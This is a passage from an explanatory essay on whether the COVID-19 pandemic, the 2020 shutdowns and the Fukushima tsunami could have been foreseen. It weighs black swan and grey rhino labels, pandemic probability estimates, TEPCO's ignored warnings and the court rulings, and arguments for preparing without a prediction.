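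The most detailed American warning came from Crimson Contagion, a pandemic exercise that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran between January and August 2019. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) covers the last part, held on August 13–16 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and carry it home by air, and doctors find the first American case in Chicago. The forecast for the United States was 110 million people ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead.

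The exercise revealed specific weaknesses:

- HHS was supposed to lead the federal response, but it had no means of assigning tasks to other departments.
- The main disaster relief fund would probably be unavailable, because the law didn't define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster.
- HHS would need more than $10 billion in new money immediately to secure vaccines and other supplies.
- The country couldn't make enough masks, syringes, vaccines or drugs, and it couldn't count on imports because other countries would be buying them too.

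HHS appears to have written the scenario before the real outbreak, although the final report is dated January 2020. Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* describes an October 2019 draft with the same casualty figures, and slides that the City of Chicago (2019) presented on September 18 already list the exercises and the H7N9 scenario. We can't infer from the exercise how probable officials thought a pandemic was. HHS gave a 90% chance that its imaginary outbreak would be very severe, but that was a forecast within the story.

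On the same day as the Chicago presentation, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body convened by the World Bank and the WHO, published its first annual report, *A World at Risk* (2019). The board warned of "a very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy, and said that "the world is not prepared". It had reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had implemented many of them poorly or not at all. It gave no probability or date for such a pandemic.

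A month later, on October 18, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners ran an exercise called Event 201 about an imaginary new coronavirus. *The Event 201 scenario* ends after 18 months with 65 million people dead, and it warns that a severe pandemic could set off "major cascading economic and societal consequences". People had been running pandemic exercises for years, and most didn't involve coronaviruses, so the timing and the choice of virus are less uncanny than they look.

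### Preparing for influenza

Nearly all the other planning was for influenza. Fan and colleagues had recommended this focus because, according to the insurers' model, influenza would probably cause most pandemic deaths. The recommendation was reasonable given the historical record, but it left a gap in planning for other diseases.

Before COVID-19, pandemic influenza had long been near the top of Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of emergencies it plans for. The 2015 edition put the chance of an influenza pandemic within five years at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2. The 2017 edition estimated that one could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain. It listed other new infectious diseases separately, estimating that an outbreak might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100.

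The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, concentrated more on coping with illness and death than on stopping the disease from spreading. The inquiry found that two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, so this one was not a black swan. It called the government's failure to include such a scenario in its risk assessments a fundamental error.

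British planners treated the small size of past coronavirus outbreaks as a guide to the largest one they needed to prepare for, but with a fat-tailed danger the largest event so far is a poor guide to the next. Their error is easy to understand. Barth and Schreft report that SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2002–2003 and killed fewer than 800. People with SARS were most infectious in their second week of illness, so doctors could stop the disease by isolating anyone with symptoms. COVID-19 was most infectious before symptoms appeared or soon afterwards, which made such containment unrealistic.

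Singapore drew a different lesson from SARS. Mothership credits the country's early success against COVID-19 to that experience and argues that its preparations prove the pandemic was foreseeable. The preparations do show that a government could foresee another dangerous coronavirus and prepare for one, but they can't show that Singapore expected a pandemic of this size.

### Taleb's case for a white swan

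Taleb wrote about the outbreak while it was still small. On January 26, 2020, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) called for limits on people's movement. By then, China had restricted travel for tens of millions of people, and doctors had found cases in many other countries. The WHO declared an international emergency four days later.

Norman and colleagues argue that past epidemics understate how fast a new one can spread, because infections multiply and people travel more than they used to. Early measurements are also likely to be too low. A few "superspreaders" cause a large share of infections, so it takes a long time to learn how many people the average patient infects, and deaths lag behind cases. Most of the unknowns, such as whether people without symptoms could infect others, could make the outcome much worse but not much better. They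 conclude that governments should restrict movement early, when they know least about the disease, because restrictions cause limited losses while a spreading pandemic could cause losses without limit.

Their worry about people without symptoms was justified. But they list only the errors that make a new disease look too mild. Early counts also miss many mild cases, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is.

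The note is good evidence of what governments could have known in late January, but it didn't forecast that this outbreak would become a pandemic. Norman and colleagues write that "Outbreaks are inevitable" and that failing to act will eventually be ruinous, in this outbreak or a later one. Their advice would have been just as sound if the virus had died out in February. But they don't explain how to choose which outbreaks deserve such a response. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reports that the WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events between 2011 and 2018, or about 185 a year. Only a few involved a new pathogen spreading quickly between people, but governments would still need a rule for recognising those few.

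Taleb told Bloomberg at the end of March that the pandemic "was a white swan". He was irritated that people called it a black one, and said governments and companies had no excuse for being unprepared. The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan* quotes his complaint that governments "did not want to spend pennies in January" and would now have to spend trillions. He also told the magazine that he hadn't meant "black swan" to be a cliché for every bad surprise.

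The historical record supports him about pandemics as a class. Deadly epidemics have recurred for as long as people have kept records, and nothing suggests that they have stopped. But in the same interview he said that September 11 "was definitely a black swan", which judges September 11 as a particular event and COVID-19 as one of a class. Judged as a particular event, COVID-19 could not have been predicted either.

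The two still differ somewhat, because SARS had already shown that a coronavirus could emerge in China, infect people and spread to other continents by air travel, whereas nobody had deliberately flown an airliner into a skyscraper before 9/11.

### Wucker's case for a grey rhino

Wucker also rejected the black swan label in a March 2020 article for the *Washington Post*. She argued that pandemics are both highly probable and highly damaging, and that she had coined "gray rhino" for exactly this kind of danger.

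She and Taleb agree that people could have expected a pandemic, but calling it a grey rhino, as she does, also implies that people neglected the danger. A white swan doesn't require neglect, so for Singapore, which had prepared after SARS, the pandemic was closer to a white swan than to a grey rhino.

Other sources provide good evidence of neglect. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board described "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments act during each scare and then forget about it. This resembles Wucker's stages of response, except that governments go back to the beginning after each panic. *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* (Sharma et al.) notes that policy analysts were calling pandemics a "neglected dimension" of global security long before COVID-19.

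The neglect was uneven, though. The US government was at least diagnosing its weaknesses in 2019, and the four or five months between the August exercise and the first cases in China left very little time to change laws and build factories. Its failure to act on the lessons of 2009 and 2014 is harder to defend. Britain had given influenza a high priority for years and had a strategy for it, but neglected the possibility that the next pandemic would be a disease other than influenza.

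Wucker's other claim is that the danger was highly probable, which depends on the length of time one has in mind.

### Certain eventually, unlikely this year

The best-known estimate of how often to expect a pandemic like COVID-19 comes from Marani and colleagues. They originally estimated once every 59 years, which Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* reported as a 2% chance in any year. The journal later published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the corrected paper gives intervals of about 129 years for COVID-19 and 880 for the 1918 influenza. The corrected chance of an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 is about 0.8% a year.

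The 2% figure still has support from Sharma et al., who simulated future epidemics and estimated that an event with as many deaths as COVID-19 has an annual probability of 2% to 3%. They think even this estimate is probably too low, because they included only some of the pathogens that could cause such an event.

If the chance is p every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such pandemic in n years is

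1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 2% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 18% over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 64% over fifty.

| Chance per year | Basis | In 4 years | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Marani and colleagues, corrected | 3% | 7% | 32% | 54% |
| 1% | A 2018 study's assumption, cited by The Conversation | 4% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | The original 2021 figure; Sharma et al., low end | 8% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
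| 3% | Sharma et al., high end | 11% | 26% | 78% | 95% |

Given the figures in any row of this table, a president could truthfully say that a pandemic like COVID-19 probably wouldn't happen during a four-year term, and Taleb could truthfully say that one was bound to happen eventually. An official who believed both might still have been wrong to put off preparing, because a 3% to 11% chance of losing millions of lives is worth spending a lot of money to reduce.

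The table is more useful for this comparison than for choosing the right row. Marani and colleagues measured COVID-19 by its reported deaths, about 2.5 million a year. The WHO's estimate of excess deaths implies about three times that rate, and in their model tripling an epidemic's intensity roughly doubles the interval between such epidemics. They also consider how deadly the disease would have been without lockdowns and other measures. Using a study that found up to eight times as many deaths in some countries, they get an interval of 523 years and a 17% chance of such an epidemic in a hundred-year lifetime. (The paper's summary still has the old figure of 38%.)

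But they fear that environmental change could triple the number of new outbreaks. That would raise their estimated probability of a COVID-like epidemic from 0.8% to about 2.3% a year, or 69% over fifty years.

Both studies appeared after the pandemic, so they can't show what officials knew beforehand, but the insurers' model in Fan and colleagues and the British risk register can. The register put the chance of an influenza pandemic at between 5% and 50% over five years, or roughly 1% to 13% a year if the risk is constant. That range includes pandemics much milder than COVID-19, but its upper half is closer to "highly probable" than any figure in the table.

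### Black, grey or neither

Barth and Schreft list three works that call the pandemic a black swan and two that call it grey, and side with the first group. They accept that there had been earlier pandemics and that experts had long warned of another, but they call this one a black swan because it "dramatically altered understanding" of how fast a disease could spread around the world and how much supply chains depended on one another. They also point to the size of the reaction. The US Congress passed an enormous relief law within days, companies sent their employees home to work, and new partnerships between governments and industry produced vaccines in record time.

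As with September 11, the reaction to COVID-19 is weak evidence that it was a surprise. Barth and Schreft's argument about new knowledge is better, but the earlier warnings undermine it. Taleb wrote in 2007 that travel would speed up the spread of disease, and HHS concluded in 2019 that the world wouldn't be able to make enough medical supplies. Most people in business and government probably hadn't absorbed either point, which matters because Barth and Schreft's standard is common understanding. But they also hold that the first event of a kind makes later ones grey, and by that reasoning no pandemic in many centuries could have been a black swan.

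Barth and Schreft call the crisis a black swan, but they classify one part of it differently. The market for US government bonds nearly seized up in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to buy large amounts of bonds. They call this a white swan because the same markets had been under stress in 2008, 2014 and 2019. They could also have classified the disease separately from the shutdowns.

Tetlock and colleagues call the pandemic "grayish", which fits their treatment of foreseeability as a matter of degree. A forecaster who gave a pandemic either the 1% or the 10% chance in their example from autumn 2019 would have considered it neither inconceivable nor sure to happen soon.

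John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, reject the black swan label for a different reason. They finished their book *Radical Uncertainty* before the outbreak, and Kay, in *Coronavirus*, reprints its prediction that "we must expect to be hit by an epidemic" caused by a virus that didn't yet exist. They argue that a true black swan is something people can't imagine, as a smartphone would have been a century ago. Nobody could have asked how probable the wheel was before its invention, because asking would have meant inventing it. People could imagine a pandemic, so on their definition COVID-19 was not a black swan.

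Kay and King also deny that COVID-19 was a low-probability event, because they think nobody can put a meaningful probability on a catastrophic pandemic. Its impact depends at least as much on the state of medicine as on the germ, and medicine keeps changing. Plague killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but doctors can now cure it with antibiotics. They conclude that people can discuss such dangers only by telling stories about them.

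The revised estimates partly support them. A single correction more than doubled the interval that Marani and colleagues had calculated, and estimates for roughly the same event run from 0.8% to 3% a year. But a fourfold range is still useful to a government. It rules out both an annual probability of one in ten thousand, which might justify doing nothing, and one in two, which would justify an emergency programme. Stories can't narrow the probability in this way. The Crimson Contagion exercise was a very good story, but it gave its participants no way to tell whether they should spend more on pandemics or on earthquakes.

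### Did anyone foresee the shutdowns?

Danco argues in *Black Swan Events*, written during the first wave of closures, that people foresaw the pandemic but not its economic consequences. He thinks they had imagined either the medical effects or the end of civilisation, but not what would happen if nobody could leave home for months and every small business closed at once. He invites readers to send him any example of someone who had.

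His evidence is that new claims for unemployment benefit in America passed 3 million in one week. Measured against the previous fifty years, this was a "30-sigma" event, or thirty standard deviations from the average, which is effectively impossible under a bell curve. Danco rightly takes this as a sign that the bell curve was the wrong model. In ordinary times, job losses in Seattle and Tampa are largely independent, so the national total stays fairly stable. An order to stay at home affects both cities on the same day. Like the turkey's record of a thousand feedings, decades of unemployment figures contained no example of such an event.

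Some people had foreseen parts of it. Fan and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would reduce world output by about 5%, and that people's efforts to avoid infection would cause some 60% of the loss. Avoidance alone would therefore reduce output by about 3%, which is close to the actual fall in 2020, although the World Bank had assumed a much deadlier disease. In the Crimson Contagion exercise, HHS examined social distancing and remote working, and several states closed their schools at different times, which confused the participants. Quarantine is ancient, and Barth and Schreft trace the first formal example by a city-state to the plague of 1347–1351.

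None of these sources describes governments on several continents ordering most businesses to close at about the same time and keeping them closed for weeks or months. The World Bank's estimate covers the cost of avoiding infection in general, and the states in the exercise closed schools but not whole economies. The British strategy of 2011 also gave little indication of such closures, because it assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. Danco's claim therefore holds for the scale of the shutdowns but not for the idea behind them.

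It also holds only until late January 2020. By January 26, the restrictions in China were public knowledge, and Norman and colleagues were recommending "drastically pruning contact networks" elsewhere. Anyone who followed the news from Wuhan could see that a government might confine a large city, and had several weeks to consider what would happen if their own government did the same.

### Applying the four tests

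The four tests for judging foreseeability without hindsight give different results for the three events:

| Test | A deadly respiratory pandemic | This coronavirus, in late 2019 | Worldwide shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated warning | Many, from 2005 to October 2019 | SARS and Event 201 pointed to the type of virus; nothing gave the place or date | Partial: school closures, distancing, cost of avoiding infection |
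| Stated odds | 0.5–1% a year for a 1918-scale influenza; about 2% for milder ones | None | None |
| False alarms | Several, including the 2009 influenza | Many outbreaks that stayed small | Too few warnings to count |
| Power to act | Yes, over many years | General measures before the outbreak; specific ones from January 2020 | Yes, since governments ordered them |

The false alarms help explain why governments were slow. In 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, and health authorities prepared for a serious one. According to Barth and Schreft, it killed about as many people as a typical influenza season. SARS had also caused great alarm and then disappeared. An official who remembered both could reasonably doubt the next warning, but not that the danger existed, because neither episode made a severe pandemic less likely in the long run.

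A deadly respiratory pandemic was a white swan, because people knew one would come and some had published rough odds. If "highly probable" in Wucker's definition means over several decades, the pandemic was also a grey rhino for governments that had accepted the warnings but left the known gaps open. Over a single term in office, the odds were too low to meet that definition, and "neglected white swan" would describe the failure better.

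COVID-19 was a grey swan. Coronaviruses were familiar, and SARS had shown how one could reach people and cross borders, but nobody had good grounds for estimating how likely one was to spread too easily to contain. Nobody could have predicted that it would emerge in Wuhan in December 2019, but that doesn't make it a black swan, because people don't know the date and place of a white swan in advance either.

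The shutdowns came closest to a black swan. The label fits the owner of a restaurant or small shop, who had decades of experience and no reason to imagine that the law would close every competitor on the same day. Pandemic planners had rehearsed smaller closures and knew that avoiding infection would be expensive, so for them a general shutdown was a grey swan whose size they badly underestimated. Governments were partly responsible for the decision to shut down, and they couldn't have predicted in 2019 exactly what they would decide, but they could have worked out how to pay people who were ordered to stay at home.

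## Does calling an event unforeseeable excuse a failure to prepare?

When governments closed businesses in spring 2020, many companies had little cash in reserve. Some of their defenders said they deserved public money because nobody could have seen the pandemic coming. People offer the same excuse after most catastrophes. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. Nobody could have foreseen the event.
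2. Nobody can prepare for an event they can't foresee.
3. Nobody is to blame for failing to do the impossible.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame for being unprepared.

The third premise is sound or nearly so. The first is often true of the particular event but false of the kind of event it is, and sometimes it is true only because people avoided finding out. The second is false whenever a precaution works against many different shocks. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only about blame, while the people who offer the excuse often want someone else to bear the loss.

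### The airline bailouts

Taleb and the investor Mark Spitznagel wrote Incerto's *Corporate Socialism* (2020) in March 2020, about the US government's plans to rescue the airlines and the aircraft maker Boeing. They complained that people were calling the pandemic a black swan to excuse the lack of planning. They replied that it was a white swan, and that companies should have been prepared even if it had been a black swan, because a company doesn't have to predict a specific disaster to know that it needs a buffer. They point out that people have two kidneys although they can live with less than one. Many companies had instead spent their cash, or even borrowed money, to buy back their own shares.

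Taleb and Spitznagel accept that the government had to save the airlines, because the public needs them, but object to saving their shareholders and highly paid managers too. If managers keep their bonuses from good years while taxpayers cover the losses in bad ones, nobody in the company has much reason to pay for insurance or hold cash. They name this arrangement after Robert Rubin, who received $120 million from the bank Citi and, citing uncertainty, kept it after the 2008 crisis. Taleb's earlier list, *TEN PRINCIPLES FOR A BLACK-SWAN-ROBUST WORLD*, proposed that governments nationalise whatever they may have to bail out.

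Gruber (2020) quotes a CNBC host who, in April 2020, called the pandemic a natural disaster and asked why anybody deserved "to get wiped out". The question treats a lost investment as a punishment, but shareholders can lose money without having done anything wrong. They collect the profits in good years because they have agreed to bear the losses in bad ones. So a company could be blameless for failing to prepare for an unforeseeable event, and that still might not give taxpayers a reason to compensate its owners.

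The companies' better argument was that governments had ordered many of the closures. But that applies at least as strongly to the restaurants, tour guides and barbers who, as Taleb and Spitznagel complain, couldn't afford lobbyists.

The essay doesn't say how large a buffer should be. An airline with enough cash to last three months without passengers would have run out by the summer of 2020. Spitznagel runs a fund that profits from market crashes, so he has an interest in persuading investors to protect themselves, although the argument for buffers is valid regardless of who makes it.

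### What TEPCO knew before the tsunami

The fullest test of the excuse comes from Japan. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water disabled the emergency generators, so workers could no longer cool the reactors, and three melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), said repeatedly that the tsunami was "beyond the scope of the assumption" (*soteigai* in Japanese), according to a news story that Library Chronicles (2011) reposted.

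TEPCO had received several warnings, and the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022) sets out the most important ones. In July 2002 a government committee of earthquake experts published a forecast for the Japan Trench, off Fukushima's coast. The committee said that an earthquake like the one that caused the Meiji Sanriku tsunami of 1896 could happen anywhere along the trench, with a probability of around 20% in the next 30 years. After the regulator told operators in 2006 to recheck their plants, TEPCO asked an affiliated company to apply the forecast to Fukushima Daiichi. In spring 2008 the affiliate reported that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres above sea level, but the reactor buildings stood at 10 metres. TEPCO began to study countermeasures but decided not to take any immediately, and instead asked the Japan Society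 of Civil Engineers to examine the forecast.

Geologists had found traces of the Jogan tsunami, a huge tsunami in the year 869. In 2009 one of them, Yukinobu Okamura, told a government panel that ignoring it was unacceptable. TEPCO looked for sediment from that tsunami and, according to the chronology it published after the accident, found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. On March 7, 2011, four days before the accident, TEPCO went over the newer tsunami estimates with the regulator.

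According to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO argued in its defence that the 2008 figure came from a trial calculation that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". No such tsunami had ever started off Fukushima, so engineers had modelled the 1896 earthquake as if it had happened farther down the coast. This describes the method fairly but is a poor reason to dismiss the result. Taleb's turkey had no past experience of the butcher either, and the point of the 2002 forecast was that a gap in the record didn't make that stretch of the trench safe.

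These warnings had dates, and one put the chance of such an earthquake at 20% in 30 years, or about 0.7% a year for the whole trench. If a quarter of these earthquakes struck close enough to flood the plant, the chance of a flood would be about 1 in 540 each year, or roughly 5% over 30 years. That is too low for Wucker's "highly probable", so for TEPCO a tsunami above the level of the reactors was a grey swan. TEPCO still needed to act, because nuclear engineers work to much stricter limits. An international advisory group had set a target for existing plants of no more than one severely damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. If a flood would destroy a core, the risk from flooding alone was almost twenty times the target.

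### Five meanings of "beyond assumptions"

Tomio Kinoshita, an emeritus professor at Kyoto University, explains in Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Assumptions & the Unforeseen* (2012) that engineers have to design for some assumed maximum, and that any decent designer knows that reality may exceed it. He finds that people use *soteigai* for five different situations:

| Why the danger was outside the assumptions | Kinoshita's example |
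|---|---|
| Its probability was extremely low | A meteorite hitting a reactor |
| Most experts thought it unlikely, though a minority disagreed | A magnitude 9 earthquake with a tsunami above 10 metres |
| Protection cost too much | Utilities doing no more than official bodies asked |
| Planners were overconfident | A total loss of power at the plant |
| Nobody noticed it | Engineers relying on a foreign reactor design |

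Only the last of these could be a black swan. In the other four, somebody thought of the danger and left it out, for reasons that range from excellent to very poor. So when an operator says an event was "beyond assumptions", we still don't know whether it was unforeseeable, because the operator may have chosen the assumptions itself.

Kinoshita puts the tsunami in the second group and has some sympathy for the engineers, who had to weigh a minority view that rested partly on thousand-year-old documents. He is harsher about the loss of power. Under government safety guidelines, operators didn't have to consider a complete loss of alternating current, on the assumption that workers would restore the lines or repair the emergency equipment within eight hours.

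### The commission and the courts

Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) calls the accident "manmade" and concludes that its direct causes "were all foreseeable". The commission found that TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA had told operators that they needn't consider such a blackout because it was improbable, then asked them to write the justification themselves. TEPCO had also put off a review of earthquake safety from 2009 to 2016, and it opposed new regulations partly because they would weaken its position in lawsuits.

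According to a later inquiry, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), the excuse became part of the system because the government promoted nuclear power while private companies ran the plants. A company could therefore always say "we kept the standards the government told us".

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission, wrote that the commission's goal was not to lay blame. He attributed the disaster to Japanese habits such as obedience and groupism, and thought that other Japanese in the same jobs might well have done no better. This comes close to reviving the excuse, because if a whole culture is responsible, no executive has to explain the decision of 2008. The explanation also fits the facts badly, since the Onagawa plant, which another Japanese company had built on higher ground, was closer to the earthquake and shut down safely.

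The courts have mostly sided with the defendants. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state didn't have to compensate residents. The court accepted the 2008 estimate as a reasonable worst case, but held that if the minister had forced TEPCO to act on it, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall, and the wall would probably have failed. Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023) summarises the ruling as a finding that the disaster was unforeseeable, which was not the court's reason.

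The court's comparison shows how hindsight can make an estimate look more accurate than it was. The estimate of 15.7 metres above sea level was close to the flood's actual height of about 15.5 metres, but it applied only to the south-east side of the site. The estimate had no water coming over the east side, and it put the flood around the buildings at no more than about 2.6 metres deep, when the actual depth reached 5.5 metres. A wall built to match the estimate would have been concentrated in the wrong place.

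The answer then depends on whether a wall was the only reasonable response. One of the judges, Hiroyuki Kanno, argued in a separate opinion that no expert had seriously proposed other protection, such as watertight buildings, before the accident. He thought that demanding it now would mean judging the government with hindsight, and compared this to blaming a railway for lacking a safety device that no other railway had installed. He also admitted that it was hard not to feel that TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow".

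Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Fukushima Could Have Been Prevented*, apply international standards instead, and argue that TEPCO and the regulator could have prevented the accident by following them. After September 11, for example, US regulators told nuclear operators to prepare for a total loss of power in a terrorist attack, and they informed NISA, which did nothing with the information. Kanno's argument is therefore strongest if one counts only what Japanese engineers considered normal. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that some experts criticised the court for clearing the government without examining the major issues. The lower court, by contrast, had placed the burden of proof on the state, asking it to show that protective measures would have failed.

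The criminal case depended on whether the executives could have foreseen the tsunami. Public prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of three former executives over the deaths of 44 elderly patients during or after the evacuation. World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* covers their first acquittal, by the Tokyo District Court. One of the three later died, and the Supreme Court made the acquittals of the other two final in March 2025. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the court held that the 2002 forecast wasn't considered reliable enough for them to have predicted a tsunami of that size.

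In a separate case in July 2022, a court ordered former executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, about $99 billion, for failing to take better precautions. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order in June 2025.

| Decision | Main question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary commission, 2012 | Could the organisations have foreseen and prevented the accident? | Yes |
| Supreme Court, 2022 | Would an order from the government have prevented it? | Probably not |
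| Tokyo courts, 2022 and 2025 | Do former executives owe the company damages? | Yes, then no on appeal |
| Supreme Court, 2025 | Were the executives criminally negligent? | No |

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are answering different questions. The commission blamed organisations and said the root cause wasn't any individual's competence, while a criminal court has to judge individuals and needs much stronger proof. The two sides do disagree about how seriously TEPCO should have taken the 2002 forecast, but a forecast can be good enough to justify moving a generator uphill and still too uncertain to convict someone for ignoring it.

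Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable for damage whether or not they were negligent, so TEPCO can owe compensation even if a court finds that its executives could not have foreseen the accident. In one such case, reported in Xinhua's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026), an Osaka court ordered TEPCO on September 2, 2026 to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 evacuees who had sued. It did not order the state to pay anything. Other evacuees had settled with the company shortly before, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

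The law also required each nuclear site to have a small buffer of 120 billion yen in insurance or deposits. As Kanno notes, the state has provided TEPCO with about 10 trillion yen to compensate victims, more than 80 times as much.

### Foreseeability in contracts

Many contracts contain a *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party that can't perform because of an event beyond its control. In American and English law, the wording of the clause largely decides the case. If it lists wars and floods, a party can normally rely on them even though both are foreseeable. By listing them, both sides showed that they had foreseen them and agreed who would bear the loss.

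Foreseeability can matter more when a party relies on a vague phrase such as "any other cause" beyond its control. In *TEC Olmos v. ConocoPhillips* (2018), a Texas appeals court refused to excuse a company that had lost its financing for an oil well when the oil price fell. The clause didn't mention prices, and the fall was foreseeable. Article 1218 of the French Civil Code defines force majeure to include only events that a party couldn't reasonably have foreseen when it signed the contract, and whose effects it couldn't avoid by appropriate measures.

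The auction house Phillips guaranteed a seller at least $5 million for a painting by Rudolf Stingel, which it planned to auction in New York in May 2020. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped the auction, Phillips cancelled the agreement, and the seller sued. The contract allowed Phillips to withdraw because of circumstances beyond the parties' "reasonable control", and gave natural disasters as one example. A federal judge ruled for Phillips in December 2020, and an appeals court agreed in 2022. The outcome did not depend on whether experts had warned of a pandemic.

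After the lockdown in France reduced demand for electricity, the energy supplier Total Direct Énergie wanted to suspend its contract to buy nuclear power from EDF at a fixed price. This contract did allow suspension only for an unforeseeable event. The Paris commercial court ruled for Total in May 2020, citing how suddenly the virus had spread, and on what scale, as signs that nobody could have foreseen it. That is weak evidence, because a foreseeable event can also be sudden and enormous. The ruling makes more sense if the judge meant this particular outbreak, since a company signing an electricity contract in 2019 could hardly have planned around its date.

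Contract law offers limited support for the excuse that an event was unforeseeable. Courts sometimes release a party from a promise, but they do so to divide a loss between two parties who could have agreed to divide it differently. Their rulings do little to settle whether either party should have kept a reserve.

### Culpable ignorance

People can also be responsible for not knowing. The philosopher Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know about the danger because he hadn't read a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the harmful act, which he did in good faith, from the earlier failure that left him ignorant, and asks whether blame for the failure carries over to the act. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that ignorance is culpable only if it results from a choice the person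 knew was wrong at the time. Their critics reply that carelessness is enough, because a doctor who never wonders whether his knowledge is out of date is already at fault. On Zimmerman and Rosen's view, Bazerman's busy managers, who half-notice something worrying and don't look further, will mostly escape blame. TEPCO's position in 2008 was different because it already had the estimate. It may have asked for more research to resolve honest doubts about the forecast or, as the commission believed, because it wanted a delay, which would have prolonged its ignorance. Either way, it knew that the question was open and kept the reactors running without extra protection.

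### Preparing without a prediction

Fukushima Daiichi itself provides a counterexample to the second premise of the excuse, that nobody can prepare for an event they can't foresee. Reactor 6 had an air-cooled emergency generator that didn't depend on the seawater pumps. It kept working after the tsunami, and reactors 5 and 6 both shut down safely, though it helped that they were already out of service for inspection. An air-cooled generator is useful whether a tsunami, an explosion or a blocked pipe has stopped the pumps, so planners can install one without predicting the cause.

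Barth and Schreft propose something similar for the financial system. They define resilience as the ability to withstand a shock "without damage that compromises viability". A shock may change a resilient system permanently, as long as the system keeps working. They compare the point where it stops working to a cliff, and the aim of policy is to keep the system far enough from the edge. The speed of recovery matters too. A forest that needs a century to grow back after a fire isn't resilient.

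They recommend policies with three features:

- **Adaptable.** The policy adjusts to changing conditions at least partly by itself. Unemployment insurance does this, because spending on it rises when people lose their jobs and no legislature has to meet first. Simple rules work better than finely tailored ones, which may not fit a situation nobody imagined.
- **Universal.** The policy covers nearly all firms and markets. If it covers only banks, for instance, risky business moves to companies that aren't banks.
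- **Systemic.** The policy protects the system as a whole, and not only the individual firms in it.

Governments have to impose such policies because private firms will invest too little in resilience. A bank that holds extra capital also protects its rivals, who pay nothing for it, and the capital protects the bank itself less if those rivals are weak. Governments can absorb larger losses because they can tax, but Barth and Schreft don't claim that officials are better than bankers at spotting danger.

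The record of general preparation is mixed. After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly, which helps whatever the source of the trouble. Barth and Schreft credit these rules with reducing the damage in 2020, though governments still had to intervene heavily. The rules didn't prevent the crisis among British pension funds in 2022 or the runs on American regional banks in 2023.

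Barth and Schreft call both September 11 and COVID-19 black swans, so they accept more often than most writers that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. But they conclude that if the worst shocks are the ones nobody can foresee, governments have all the more reason to build defences that don't depend on foresight.

### Ruin and the precautionary principle

A stronger argument for preparing starts from ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of increasing a player's wealth by 10% and a 1% chance of permanently wiping it out. The average gain is 8.9% a round, but the chance of surviving 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Average wealth keeps growing only because the few survivors become enormously rich. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares average gains with average losses, so it is a bad guide for anyone who has to take such a gamble repeatedly.

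In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors apply this to public policy. They argue that society should avoid any action that could cause global ruin unless its supporters can show it is safe. Uncertainty about the danger is a reason for more caution, since a poorly understood risk may have a fatter tail than anyone thinks.

They limit the principle to harm that can spread without a natural boundary. The rest of the world can recover from a local disaster, however terrible, so they leave such disasters to ordinary risk management. They treat nuclear power the same way, as long as people use it on a small enough scale. But they apply the principle to genetically modified crops, because the crops can spread and farmers everywhere may come to depend on them.

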